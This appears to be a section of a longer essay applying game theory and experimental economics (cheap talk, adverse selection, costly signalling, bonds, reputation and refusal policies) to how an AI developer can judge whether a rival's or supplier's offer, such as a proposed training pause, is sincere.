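Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, tested this kind of theory on students at the University of California, Los Angeles. A computer picked 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 and showed the number only to the sender. The sender sent the receiver a message about it, and the receiver then chose an action from 1 to 9. Receivers earned most by matching the number. Senders earned most when the action exceeded the number by an amount, called the bias, that the experimenters set and announced to both players. Any two students played each other at most once, so nobody could build a reputation with a partner.

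The table compares the results with the most informative equilibrium. A correlation of 1 between numbers and messages means complete honesty, and 0 means the messages contain no information about the numbers. The correlation between messages and actions measures how much receivers relied on the messages.

| Sender's bias | Number and message: theory | Number and message: actual | Message and action: theory | Message and action: actual |
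|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.54 |

As the theory predicts, senders became less honest and receivers less trusting as their interests moved apart. But with a bias of 4, where messages should have been worthless, senders still revealed a fair amount and receivers trusted them too much. When the message was "5", the true number averaged 3.25. Receivers earned an average of 65.84 points, while someone who ignored every message and always chose 5 could have expected 71.59. Students who played 31 rounds in a row showed no clear sign of learning. *Cheap Talk Games* (Hsieh and Wang, 2016) found similar excess honesty among Taiwanese subjects in a related game.

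One explanation for the honesty is that people follow rules of thumb, as in Crawford's model. Lafky, Lai and Lim point out that such models usually start from a person who tells the truth, and that a few steps of strategic reasoning remove only part of that honesty. Another explanation is that people dislike lying, and *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* models speakers who do.

A developer shouldn't rely much on an outsider's words or on the offer itself. Cai and Wang assigned their students to the role of sender at random, whereas a company that makes a sham offer has chosen to deceive someone. It has probably spent weeks planning the deception, and it can pick a negotiator who is comfortable with lying or who doesn't know the offer is a sham.

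### Can people spot lies?

People do not detect lies very well from what someone says. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 people who tried to tell lies from truths in real time, without special aids or training. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They correctly identified 61% of truths but only 47% of lies. As far as researchers can tell, police officers and courtroom judges do no better than students.

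These percentages make a face-to-face meeting weak evidence. Suppose the developer's chief executive meets the rival's and decides that he is honest. A typical judge believes 61% of people who are telling the truth and 53% of liars, so the odds that he is sincere should rise by a factor of 0.61/0.53, or about 1.15. A probability of 60% becomes 63%. If she decides that he is lying, it falls to 55% instead. Neither impression raises the probability above two thirds, so the meeting shouldn't change her decision.

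Judges might fail to detect lies because they look for the wrong clues or because liars give off few useful ones. *Why do lie-catchers fail* (2011) tested both explanations in four meta-analyses and mainly supported the second. If that is right, training managers to read faces won't help much. How credible a person looks does seem to influence judges. Bond and DePaulo found in later work that people believed credible-looking liars more often than truthful people who seemed less credible, according to Science News' *Lie defectives*. An outsider could take advantage of this by choosing a credible-looking person to make the offer.

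In most of this research, strangers judged short statements. A developer may have months to compare documents and earlier dealings, which are better evidence than someone's manner.

### The offer as evidence

Even if the developer ignores everything the outsider says, it still knows the outsider made the offer. In a 1970 paper on used cars, George Akerlof explained why an offer can itself be a bad sign. Owners know whether their car is any good, and at a given price the owners of bad cars are keener to sell. Economists call this adverse selection.

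Suppose a company offers to sell a developer a dataset. The dataset is worth *v* million dollars to the company, which knows *v*, and 1.5*v* million to the developer, which can make better use of it. The developer knows only that *v* is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. At a price of $60 million, the company will sell only if *v* is at most 60. Datasets for sale at that price are therefore worth an average of $30 million to their owners and $45 million to the developer, which loses $15 million on an average purchase. The developer might mistakenly expect a $15 million profit if it averaged over all datasets, including those their owners wouldn't sell at that price, because that average is $50 million to the owners and $75 million to the developer.

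The same thing happens at any price *p* up to 100. Only owners with *v* below *p* will sell, and their datasets are worth *p*/2 to them on average. The developer therefore gets an average value of 1.5 × *p*/2 = 0.75*p*, which means it loses a quarter of what it pays. Cutting the price doesn't help, because the owners of the best remaining datasets then refuse to sell. The developer should buy nothing, even though every dataset would be worth more to it than to its owner and nobody has lied to it.

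The developer would profit on average if datasets were worth more than twice as much to it as to their owners. It would also profit on average if an inspection could rule out every dataset worth less than 50 to its owner. At a price of 100, all the remaining owners would sell, and the average dataset would be worth 112.5 to the developer, giving it an average profit of 12.5. The inspection would only have to exclude the bad datasets, not measure the value of each one precisely.

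*The winner's curse in bilateral negotiations* (Samuelson and Bazerman, 1984) studies this problem as a takeover exercise, with the same 50% premium and range of values. The best bid is zero, but *Bounded awareness* (Collins) reports that MBA students mostly bid between $50 and $75 a share. A bid of $60 loses $9 on average, counting the 40% of cases in which the owner refuses. *An evaluation of learning in the bilateral winner's curse* (Ball, Bazerman and Carroll, 1991) attributes such losses to negotiators' failure to consider what the other side's decision reveals, and reports that few people corrected the mistake with practice.

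*The Origin of the Winner's Curse* (2009) removed the owner and turned the exercise into a decision for one person, while keeping the adverse selection. People still overbid, which suggests that the students hadn't simply misjudged how a self-interested owner would behave. People seem to have difficulty asking beforehand, "If I get this, what will that tell me about it?" A board can at least put that question on its agenda.

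Competition between buyers causes a similar loss. In one experiment that Thaler (1988) describes, people bid for jars worth $8. Their average estimate was only $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01, because the winner tended to be someone who had badly overestimated the value. A developer that outbids several competitors for a start-up should consider whether they saw something it missed.

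Quick agreement can be a bad sign too. The Program on Negotiation's *Try to Avoid the Winner's Curse When Negotiating* describes a buyer who gets a rug for far less than expected but feels uneasy, because the seller's acceptance suggests that the rug isn't very good. If a rival immediately accepts terms that ought to hurt it, the developer should ask why it doesn't mind them.

Adverse selection also affects the prior probability that an offer is sincere. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of a developer's rivals would honestly keep to a pause. Only 10% of these honest rivals propose one in a given year, because they are busy and their lawyers are wary. Among the 20% who would cheat, 40% propose one because they have more to gain. Out of 100 rivals, 8 honest ones and 8 cheats would propose a pause, so a proposal has only a 50% chance of being sincere. The developer should therefore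 estimate the honesty of rivals who propose pauses, which may be quite different from the honesty of rivals in general.

The timing of an offer matters for the same reason. A rival that has just finished a large training run loses little from a six-month pause, and one that has fallen behind may gain from it, so the deal can favour either of them even if they plan to honour it.

### Does this mean refusing everything?

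Adverse selection can seem to rule out all deals, because the developer has reason to distrust any deal wanted by an outsider who knows things the developer doesn't. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, trade and common knowledge*, proved a result of this kind, now usually known as the no-trade theorem. Suppose that a group of traders dislike risk, interpret evidence in compatible ways and have already made every exchange that could benefit some of them without hurting others. If each then receives private information, it won't lead them to trade further, provided that they trade only when it is common knowledge that everyone finds the trade worthwhile, meaning that they all know this, know that the others know it, and so on.

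*Learning and belief based trade* gives a short proof of a simpler version, in which the traders start with the same beliefs. If they traded in equilibrium, each would expect to do at least as well as by not trading. That would contradict the fact that no such improvement was available at the start.

Crawford's lecture describes an experiment by Brocas, Carrillo, Camerer and Wang that illustrates this reasoning. There are three equally likely states, A, B and C. Player 1 learns only whether the state is C, and Player 2 learns only whether it is A. Each then decides whether to bet. If either passes, each gets 10. If both bet, they get the amounts below.

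| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| Player 2 | 0 | 30 | 5 |

If Player 1 knows that the state is A or B, betting looks attractive because it pays 25 in A and 5 in B, an average of 15. But Player 2 would never bet on learning that the state is A, because he would get 0. A bet can therefore only happen in B, where Player 1 gets 5, so Player 1 should pass. If Player 2 has learned that the state is B or C, he should realise that Player 1 will bet only in C, where Player 2 gets 5. He should therefore pass as well, and no bet should ever take place, but in the experiment about half the subjects bet.

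One reason not to take the no-trade theorem as a description of how people behave is that it assumes rational expectations, meaning that every trader can in effect calculate the equilibrium price. *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021) objects to this assumption. Companies negotiating over AI often don't even agree on what they are pricing.

The theorem's more important assumption for a developer is that no beneficial exchanges remain. Many deals happen because the two sides need different things. A chip supplier has more chips than it can use and wants money, while a developer has money and needs chips, so both can gain without either being mistaken. Likewise, if two developers are racing but would each prefer to slow down together, a deal that would benefit both remains to be made, and the theorem gives no reason to distrust an offer to make it.

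Before asking whether an outsider is trustworthy, a developer should ask what the outsider would gain if everyone kept to the deal, and whether that gain would come at the developer's expense. The developer should answer using facts it can learn for itself, because an outsider trying to manipulate it will have a good story ready. For example, a supplier's unsold stock explains its offer better than a letter about partnership does. The developer should be very suspicious of an offer that makes sense only if the outsider knows something the developer doesn't.

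However, a real difference in needs may not be enough. In the dataset example, the developer valued everything 50% more than the owner did and still lost money by buying. The shared benefit has to be large compared with what the outsider might be hiding.

### Good deals that fail without malice

Private information can also prevent deals between sincere parties who know exactly what is for sale. Suppose a developer wants a supplier to build a custom cooling system that is worth *v* million dollars to the developer and would cost the supplier *c* million. Each knows its own figure and thinks the other's is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. A deal is worthwhile whenever *v* is greater than *c*. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that in situations like this no voluntary procedure can achieve every worthwhile deal without an outside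 subsidy.

Each side of a deal gains by exaggerating. To make honesty the best policy for both, a procedure would have to give each side the whole benefit of the deal, which would require twice the benefit that exists.

Suppose both sides write down a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the developer's price is at least as high as the supplier's. In one equilibrium, the developer bids two thirds of its value plus $8.3 million, and the supplier asks for two thirds of its cost plus $25 million. If the system is worth $60 million to the developer and costs the supplier $45 million, the developer bids $48.3 million and the supplier asks for $55 million. They make no deal, although one would have created $15 million of value.

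In this equilibrium, the two sides trade only when the gain is at least $25 million. About 44% of worthwhile deals fail, but these have smaller gains, so the two sides still get 84% of the possible benefit. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no unsubsidised procedure can do better in this example.

A developer should therefore be careful about inferring bad faith from failed talks. In this example, talks between sincere parties end without a deal 72% of the time, including cases where no worthwhile deal existed. If sham outsiders never reach a deal, a failure should lower the probability of sincerity from 60% to about 52%. An extreme opening price is also weak evidence, because sincere bargainers also ask for a better price than they would accept.

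A fixed price that neither side chose removes the reason to exaggerate, since each only has to say yes or no, and neither has to guess how much the other is exaggerating. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) showed that the right fixed price captures at least half of the possible gains if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. In the cooling example, a price of $50 million captures 75% of them, compared with 84% from the sealed bids.

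The theorem assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to each side however much it has already spent. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, found that fully efficient trade is sometimes possible without that assumption. People may also do better than the theorem allows because they are more honest than it assumes. In an experiment by Valley, Thompson, Gibbons and Bazerman, bargainers who could talk achieved more than the theoretical maximum. Farrell and Rabin take this as a sign that some people tell the truth even when they have a reason to lie. A developer that refused to talk to outsiders would lose some of the deals that this honesty makes possible.

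## Which actions show that an outsider is sincere?

Any rival can promise to pause its training, so the promise alone doesn't show that it is sincere. Suppose the rival instead paid $80 million into an account at a neutral bank, which would give the money to the developer if the rival went on training. A rival that planned to cheat would find this much less attractive than one that planned to stop. Game theorists call this a costly signal, an action that a sincere outsider can afford but a deceiver would find unprofitable.

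### When a cost separates sincere outsiders from deceivers

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) works out the condition for such a signal with an example about education. A productive worker is worth 2 to an employer and an unproductive one is worth 1, but the employer can't tell them apart. Education doesn't make anyone more productive in this example, but *y* units of it cost a productive worker *y*/2 and an unproductive worker *y*. The employer offers a wage of 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* units and 1 to everyone else.

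An unproductive applicant who gets the education ends up with 2 − *y*\*, so he won't get it if *y*\* is more than 1. A productive applicant ends up with 2 − *y*\*/2, so she will get it if *y*\* is less than 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the applicants perfectly.

An action distinguishes sincere outsiders from deceivers if a sincere outsider would gain more from being believed than it would lose by taking the action, while a deceiver would gain less than it would lose.

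In Spence's example, both groups gain the same amount from being believed, so a signal can separate them only if it costs one group more. Deceivers may be harder to screen out, because they often gain more than sincere outsiders do. Suppose a sincere rival would gain $30 million from a mutual pause, while a deceiver would gain $40 million from a pause that only the developer observed. A $35 million fee would deter the sincere rival but not the deceiver. No fee that both had to pay in full could deter only the deceiver, so the developer needs a signal that costs a deceiver more than it costs a sincere rival.

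Spence's example also shows that signals can be wasteful. A requirement of 1.9 units of education sorts applicants no better than one of 1.1, but it costs each productive applicant 0.95 instead of 0.55. If 80% of applicants were productive and education didn't exist, the employer would pay everyone the average of 1.8. With a requirement of 1.1, productive applicants keep 1.45 after paying for education and the others get 1, so all applicants are worse off. A developer shouldn't demand more proof than it needs, and it may not need any for a routine purchase where few sellers cheat.

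### Paying in advance or paying for a broken promise

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways national leaders can make their intentions credible. They can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, which is expensive whatever happens next, or they can tie their hands by making a public commitment that voters will punish them for abandoning. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands.

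When the main danger is that an outsider will break its promise, it can show sincerity by tying its hands, which means accepting a penalty for breaking the promise. For example, a rival that promises not to train a model could agree to a penalty for training one in secret. A sincere rival risks little by agreeing, because it doesn't intend to train, so the penalty falls mostly on deceivers.

Sunk costs work better against a hidden purpose than penalties for breaking a promise, because an outsider can achieve a hidden purpose without breaking its word. For example, a developer could charge bidders a non-refundable fee to read its plans. A sincere buyer can treat the fee as a small part of the price, while someone who only wants to see the plans will stay away if seeing them is worth less to them than the fee.

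In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) pointed out that Fearon's distinction combines two questions, when the sender incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. Separating them gives four kinds of cost, shown here with examples from outside offers.

| Kind of cost | When it falls | Does keeping its word save the outsider money? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
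| Sunk | In advance | No | A non-refundable fee to see the developer's accounts |
| Reducible | In advance | Yes | A deposit that the outsider gets back on completing the deal |
| Instalment | Later | No | The running costs of a joint testing laboratory |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes | A penalty for breach |

An outsider who promises to pay in instalments may stop paying, a risk that sunk costs don't carry. A promise to fund a laboratory for five years may therefore need a penalty for stopping early.

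In Quek's experiments, high costs of all four kinds made a sender more credible, but low costs did so only if they were reducible. The experiments measured how persuasive the signals were, not how much they revealed about the sender. A developer may therefore give a small refundable deposit more weight than it deserves, since a deceiver can easily afford to risk one.

### How large must a bond be?

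A bond is money or another asset that the outsider loses if it breaks its word and someone finds out. Let *D* be a deceiver's gain from cheating, *q* the probability of exposure and *B* the size of the bond. Cheating then brings *D* − *qB* on average, which is negative if

*B* > *D*/*q*.

If the deceiver gains $40 million and is exposed half the time, the bond must be more than 40/0.5 = $80 million, the amount at which the deceiver breaks even on average. A bond equal to the $40 million gain would leave the deceiver with an average profit of $20 million. If auditors caught only one cheat in ten, the bond would have to exceed $400 million.

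This calculation assumes that the deceiver keeps its $40 million even when exposed. If the auditors worked fast enough to stop it from gaining anything, a bond of $40 million would be enough, because the deceiver would have an equal chance of winning and losing that amount. The calculation also assumes that the deceiver would get nothing without cheating. If it could make $10 million by keeping the deal, cheating would earn it only $30 million more, and the bond could fall to $60 million.

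A sincere rival could lose its bond to a false accusation. Suppose it gains $30 million from the pause and auditors wrongly accuse 5% of honest companies. An $80 million bond would cost it $4 million on average, plus whatever it could have earned with the money in the meantime, so it can still accept. But if auditors caught 10% of cheats and wrongly accused 8% of honest companies, no bond would work. Deterring deceivers would take a $400 million bond, while a sincere rival would refuse any bond above $30 million / 0.08 = $375 million. In that case, better auditing would help more than a larger bond.

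Neither the outsider nor the developer should hold the bond. A developer that held it would have a reason to allege a breach, which might scare off sincere outsiders. If the two are competitors, they would also need antitrust advice, since the bond would put a financial penalty on breaking an agreement to slow down.

### Asking for evidence

If an outsider doesn't volunteer a costly signal, the developer can ask for one. Economists call this screening. The less informed side sets a test and learns from who is willing to take it.

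Proof of funds is the easiest evidence to request, but it rules out only outsiders who can't pay. Musk's letter to OpenAI did not include any.

A deposit is more demanding because the outsider could lose it. When Nvidia agreed in 2020 to buy the chip designer Arm from SoftBank, it paid a $1.25 billion deposit. The deal collapsed in 2022 after regulators objected, and SoftBank kept the money, though nothing suggests that Nvidia's offer was a sham. A sincere bidder that expects trouble from regulators may therefore refuse to put down a large deposit, or ask for a refund if they block the deal.

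A developer can ask for a break-up fee, so that a bidder who only wanted to see its plans would have to pay to withdraw. The fee has to be large enough to deter withdrawal. Musk's agreement to buy Twitter for about $44 billion included a $1 billion fee if he failed to complete the purchase in certain circumstances. That was about 2.3% of the price, which was too small to deter a buyer who had come to think he was overpaying by several billion. Twitter's stronger protection was its right to ask a court to make him complete the purchase.

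A developer can also ask the outsider to disclose something first. A rival that proposes a pause could reveal how much computing power its current training run uses and when the run will end, or it could let independent evaluators work inside its offices before asking the developer to do the same. Competitors could exploit this information, so any rival takes a risk by disclosing it. The risk should be greater for a rival that intends to cheat, because others could later compare what it said with what it did. The rival may still leave an important data centre out of its disclosure.

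Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of sincere outsiders would post a bond on request and 30% of deceivers would. If the developer starts with a 60% belief that the outsider is sincere, a posted bond raises that to 82%, above the two-thirds threshold from the earlier example, and a refusal lowers it to 18%. The developer should judge a refusal less harshly when the outsider has little cash, as a start-up might, because a demand for $80 million screens out poor outsiders along with dishonest ones. Such an outsider may be able to deposit another asset, such as source code, with a neutral third party.

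### Deceivers who would pay anyway

A bond can deter even a rich deceiver. If cheating brings in $40 million and costs $40 million on average, it is a poor investment for a billionaire too. Bonds fail against rich deceivers who have much more to gain or don't care much about money. For a large company, delaying a competitor by six months might be worth billions, and a government might not care about profit at all.

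A reckless deceiver may underestimate the chance of exposure. If it believes it has only a 10% chance of being caught, it will treat an $80 million bond as an expected cost of $8 million. A company close to bankruptcy may also take the risk, because its creditors would bear much of the loss. The manager who decides to cheat may expect to leave before anyone finds out.

A bond that doesn't deter these outsiders still compensates the developer a little. Suppose the earlier gain of 100 and loss of 200 are in millions of dollars. If the developer receives an $80 million bond in half of the cases where the outsider cheats, its average loss from cheating falls to $160 million. It should then accept if the outsider is at least 62% likely to be sincere, down from 67%. That is a small improvement against an outsider who cares only about slowing the developer down.

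It may be better to ask a rich outsider for an action that removes what it would gain by cheating. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) describes the military equivalent, in which a state gives up weapons that are useful for attack. This hurts a state that plans to expand more than one that only wants to be safe. Similarly, a rich rival may not mind losing $80 million, but renting out the chips it would have used for secret training would make that training harder.

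### What a record of honest dealing is worth

Developers can often draw on past dealings with an outsider. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies what such dealings reveal when one person repeatedly relies on another for information. The informant may be a friend, who wants what the recipient wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. The recipient can judge which he is only by his actions.

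An enemy tells the truth while the stakes are low and waits for an occasion when deceiving the recipient is worth losing her trust. If she caught him in a lie earlier, she would stop listening, and he would have used up his influence on something trivial. A double agent might supply accurate reports for years before sending the false one that matters. The recipient benefits from the accurate reports, but she should worry if the stakes suddenly rise. Sobel's theory also explains how long relationships can work without binding contracts.

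Suppose a deceiver could gain $1 million by cheating in each of five small deals, and $40 million by cheating in a large one. Behaving honestly in the small deals costs the deceiver $5 million, but this is worthwhile if it raises the chance that the developer will accept the large deal by more than 5/40, or 12.5 percentage points.

How much should five honest deals reassure the developer? Assume that sincere outsiders always behave honestly and that the developer starts at 50%. If deceivers behave honestly 80% of the time, independently in each deal, the chance that a deceiver gets through all five is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. The probability of sincerity becomes

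0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.33) ≈ 0.75.

If deceivers always behave honestly in small deals, the probability stays at 50%, and fifty more such deals wouldn't change it.

The result also depends on whether a deceiver decides separately in each deal whether to cheat. If 80% of deceivers are patient and behave honestly in all five deals, while the rest cheat in the first one, the same record raises the probability that the outsider is sincere only to 56%. A company planning a deception seems more likely to follow this second pattern, so treating each deal as independent evidence probably makes a developer too confident.

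Even the 75% figure is easy to misuse, because the chance of honest behaviour depends on the size of the deal. On the more favourable assumption, the outsider has about a 95% chance of behaving honestly in a sixth small deal, because most deceivers would do so too. If every deceiver would cheat in the large deal, the chance of honest behaviour in that deal is only 75%. Similarly, a manager who has found a supplier reliable for years may be right to count on next month's delivery but wrong to give the supplier the company's most sensitive data.

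Past dealings are most useful when the outsider could have profited by cheating. For example, a chip supplier might have delivered at the agreed price during a shortage, when other customers were offering double. If only 20% of deceivers would have done that, this one delivery raises the probability that the supplier is sincere from 50% to 83%, more than the five small deals did.

### Taking a risk to build trust

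A developer that has no such record can create a situation in which the outsider would gain by cheating. The political scientist Andrew Kydd analysed how states that distrust each other could do this in a 2000 article and a 2005 book. Yoder and Haynes set out a two-step version of his model, which can be applied to two companies considering a short pause followed by a longer one.

Each company knows whether it is sincere but doesn't know about the other. The table gives its payoffs in the main pause.

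| What happens | Sincere company | Deceiver |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 2 | 1 |
| It trains while the other pauses | 1 | 2 |
| Neither pauses | 0 | 0 |
| It pauses while the other trains | −1 | −1 |

The first pause has the same payoffs as the main one, multiplied by its relative size, *s*. Suppose each company thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the other is sincere. The aim is to find a value of *s* at which sincere companies join the first pause and deceivers don't, so that each company can decide about the main pause knowing whether the other is sincere.

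A sincere company that joins the first pause gets 2*s* + 2 over both steps if its partner is sincere, and −*s* if its partner is a deceiver. The chance of a sincere partner is 1/3, so the company averages 2/3, whatever *s* is. If it keeps training instead, it gets *s* with a sincere partner, who then refuses the main pause, and 0 with a deceiver, so it averages *s*/3. It should join if *s* is less than 2.

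A deceiver that cheats at once, by training during the first pause, gets 2*s* from a sincere partner, for an average of 2*s*/3. If it pretends to be sincere at first, it gets *s* from a sincere partner in the first pause and 2 more by cheating in the main one, but it loses *s* if its partner is also a deceiver. That averages (2 − *s*)/3, so the deceiver does better by cheating at once if *s* is more than 2/3.

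So the stakes in the first pause have to be between two thirds and twice those in the main one. If the stakes are proportional to length and the main pause lasts six months, the first should last between four months and a year. A one-month trial would be too short, because deceivers would comply with it and wait to cheat until the main pause, much as Sobel's enemy waits. The method works because sincere outsiders and deceivers lose the same amount if the other side cheats, but only deceivers give up something by not cheating.

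Kydd concluded that sincere parties can always find a suitable step, however little they trust each other at the start. That is true in this example, but the range of suitable steps shrinks quickly as trust falls. When the probability of sincerity, *t*, is below one half, the first step must be between 2*t* and 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*) times the size of the main one. At 10%, the range is 0.2 to 0.25, or roughly five to six and a half weeks. Two companies that didn't know each other's payoffs exactly could easily miss it.

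Offensive realists, who think that states have to assume the worst about one another, doubt that there is often a step that a peaceful state would take but a hostile one would not. They argue that any step risky enough to deter a hostile state from taking it will usually deter a peaceful one too.

Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates. A computer paired them at random, assigned each player to be sincere or a deceiver, and told both players the odds that the other was sincere. The stakes in the first step ranged from a fifth of those in the second step to double them. Of the players who cooperated, fewer than 60% were sincere when the first stakes were a fifth of the second, and nearly 85% were when the first stakes were double. But sincere players were less willing to risk cooperating at the higher stakes. Sincere pairs cooperated most often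 in the second step when the first stakes were in between, as the model predicts.

The players cooperated much less than the model predicts, however. When the initial chance of sincerity was one third, 60–80% of sincere pairs failed to cooperate in the second step, even at intermediate stakes. The players couldn't talk and were playing for only a dollar or two, so companies with months to negotiate might do better. Still, even a sincere rival may not respond to a developer's well-chosen first step.

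### Did Gorbachev's concessions build trust?

Kydd applied his theory to the end of the Cold War. After becoming the Soviet leader in 1985, Mikhail Gorbachev withdrew troops from Afghanistan and announced large cuts to Soviet forces in Europe. Kydd argued that these steps reassured the United States much more than promises of friendship alone would have, because a leader who wanted to expand Soviet power wouldn't have taken them.

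Sebastian Rosato disputes this in *The End of the Cold War*, a chapter of his 2021 book *Intentions in Great Power Politics*. He finds that Washington and Moscow remained acutely uncertain about each other's intentions throughout these events. In his account, the Soviet Union stopped competing because it couldn't afford to continue.

Continued uncertainty isn't a decisive objection to Kydd, since a signal can raise trust a good deal without removing all doubt. The point about money is a stronger objection, because if a hostile Soviet leader would have had to make the same cuts, the cuts were weak evidence of what Gorbachev wanted.

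It's also unclear how much American leaders relied on costly signals. Yarhi-Milo, in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, argues that policymakers sometimes ignore such signals and pay more attention to vivid personal information, even when it takes less sacrifice to produce. Her evidence comes from 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports on three cases, including the Reagan administration's view of the Soviet Union. In Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*, she says that American intelligence agencies doubted during Reagan's second term that Gorbachev really wanted to cooperate, and that Reagan disregarded their reports. If Reagan's impression of Gorbachev influenced him more than the troop withdrawals did, the outcome supports Kydd's theory less than it first appears to.

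A developer may face the same problem as Washington did if a rival stops training and invites it to do the same. The rival may be giving up progress to show good faith, or it may have run out of money or be waiting for new chips. The developer should ask whether the rival could have kept training. If it couldn't, it gave up nothing by stopping, and the developer should give the pause about as much weight as a promise.

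## When should a developer refuse?

Sometimes an outsider can't or won't send a signal that a deceiver wouldn't find worth sending, and the developer has to decide without one. The developer can use Coleman's threshold to judge whether a single offer is worth accepting. But outsiders also learn how a developer usually responds and consider this when deciding whether to approach it. A developer should therefore treat refusal as a general policy as well as a response to a particular offer.

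### Refusing often enough to deter shams

Suppose a sham offer costs an outsider *k* to make and brings it *S* if the developer engages. If the developer engages with probability *e*, the sham earns *eS* − *k* on average, so it loses money when

*e* < *k*/*S*.

With *k* = 1 and *S* = 5, the limit is 20%. If a developer is known to engage with only 19% of the offers it can't tell apart, a sham outsider would be slightly worse off for making an offer.

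The developer also loses sincere deals under this policy. Suppose 60 outsiders are considering making a sincere offer and 40 are considering making a sham one. As before, the developer gains 100 from a sincere deal and loses 200 from a sham. For simplicity, assume engaging always leads to a deal.

| Policy | Sincere deals | Sham deals | Developer's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engage with every offer | 60 | 40 | −2,000 |
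| Refuse every offer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Engage with just under 20% of offers | About 12 | 0 | About 1,200 |

Engaging with a few randomly chosen offers works best here, but the developer then turns away about 48 sincere outsiders, whose deals would have been worth 4,800 in total.

The policy is also hard to keep to. Once the shams stay away, every remaining offer is sincere, and the developer will want to engage with all of them. If outsiders expect it to give in, the shams come back. Without a firm commitment, the equilibrium has 30 of the 40 shams approaching the developer, which engages with 20% of all offers. It then makes 12 sincere deals and 6 sham ones, and the gains and losses cancel out. The developer earns its 1,200 only if outsiders believe it will keep refusing when almost every offer looks good.

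Random refusal may also deter sincere outsiders. If a proposal also costs a sincere outsider 1, it will make one only if the deal is worth more than 5 to it. Random refusal can therefore work against someone who wants a quick look at the developer's plans, because a real buyer usually has more to gain. It works badly against false promises. In the earlier example of a mutual pause, a deceiver stood to gain $40 million and a sincere rival $30 million. If both pay the same to make the proposal, any refusal rate that deters the deceiver will also deter the sincere rival.

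Changing *k* or *S* is usually better than refusing more often. A non-refundable fee of 3 would raise the cost of a sham from 1 to 4, and the developer could then engage with almost 80% of offers. If the developer instead revealed less in early talks, so that a sham gained only 2, it could engage with almost half of offers without charging a fee.

Refusing, however often, doesn't deter an outsider that profits from being refused. If a sham offer costs 1 and brings in 2 through publicity alone, the outsider gains 1 even when the developer always says no. Altman instantly refused Musk's bid, for example, but Musk had already made his price public.

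### Accepting unfair offers some of the time

Suppose a chip supplier and a developer could gain 100 between them from a contract, and the supplier offers the developer 30. The developer would gain by accepting, but suppliers would then learn to offer it 30. If it refused everything below 50, it would lose deals with suppliers who honestly think they deserve more than half.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, suggested a compromise in which a negotiator can accept a deal he considers unfair, provided that the other side also gets less than it would have from a fair one. In his example, two players would earn 12 each by cooperating for four rounds and 8 each by never cooperating. The first player thinks 12 each is fair, while the second thinks he should get 13 and his partner 11. They could settle on 10 for the first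 player and 11 for the second. The second player gets less than the 12 he would have had by agreeing to an equal split, so he gains nothing by demanding more, but both still do better than 8. *Cooperative Oracles* generalises this to games in which each player has its own set of outcomes that it considers fair.

With a single yes-or-no offer, the developer can apply the same idea by accepting at random. The supplier that offers 30 keeps 70 if the developer accepts. If the developer accepts with probability *a*, the supplier expects 70*a*, which is less than the 50 it would get from offering an equal split when *a* is below 5/7, or about 71%. In general, if the developer thinks half is fair and the outsider offers a smaller share *x*, the developer should accept with a probability just under 0.5/(1 − *x*).

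| Developer's share of the gain | Accept with probability just under | Developer's average gain, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 83% | 33 |
| 30% | 71% | 21 |
| 20% | 63% | 13 |
| 10% | 56% | 6 |

If a supplier sincerely believes that it deserves 60%, the deal still goes through about five times in six. A greedier supplier fails more often. The rule works only if the supplier knows it in advance and the developer sticks to its refusals. If the supplier could repeat its offer of 30 once after a refusal, its chance of success would rise to about 92% and its average gain to 64, so it would again benefit from being greedy.

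The rule also requires the developer to recognize that an offer is unfair, so it is useful against open greed but doesn't help a developer work out whether an offer is a sham. A deceiver that doesn't intend to hand anything over can offer 50% or 60%, and a developer following the rule will accept every time. An outsider can also lie about the size of the gain. If the supplier persuades the developer that the contract is worth only 60 in total, when it is really worth 100, an offer of 30 looks like an equal split, and the supplier keeps 70.

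### Posing as immovable

A developer might hope to get better terms by refusing flatly and waiting for the other side to give in. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) studies negotiations in which each side might be obstinate and never change its demand. Even if obstinate negotiators are rare, a flexible one has a reason to imitate them. Levin's (2006) lecture notes on the model, also titled *Bargaining and Reputation*, compare the result to a war of attrition, in which each side holds out hoping the other will quit first.

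Suppose the supplier and the developer each demand 60 of the 100, and the deal loses 1% of its value every week. A side that gives in gets 40, and waiting another week reduces that by 0.4. A side gets 60, or 20 more, if the other gives in first. Holding out for another week is just worthwhile if the other side has a 2% chance of giving in during that week, since 2% of 20 is 0.4. In equilibrium, both sides give in at about this rate, and if obstinate negotiators are rare, the first concession takes about 25 weeks on average. Each flexible side can expect only 40, which it could have got by giving in on the first day, and the delay wastes the extra 20 that both were holding out for.

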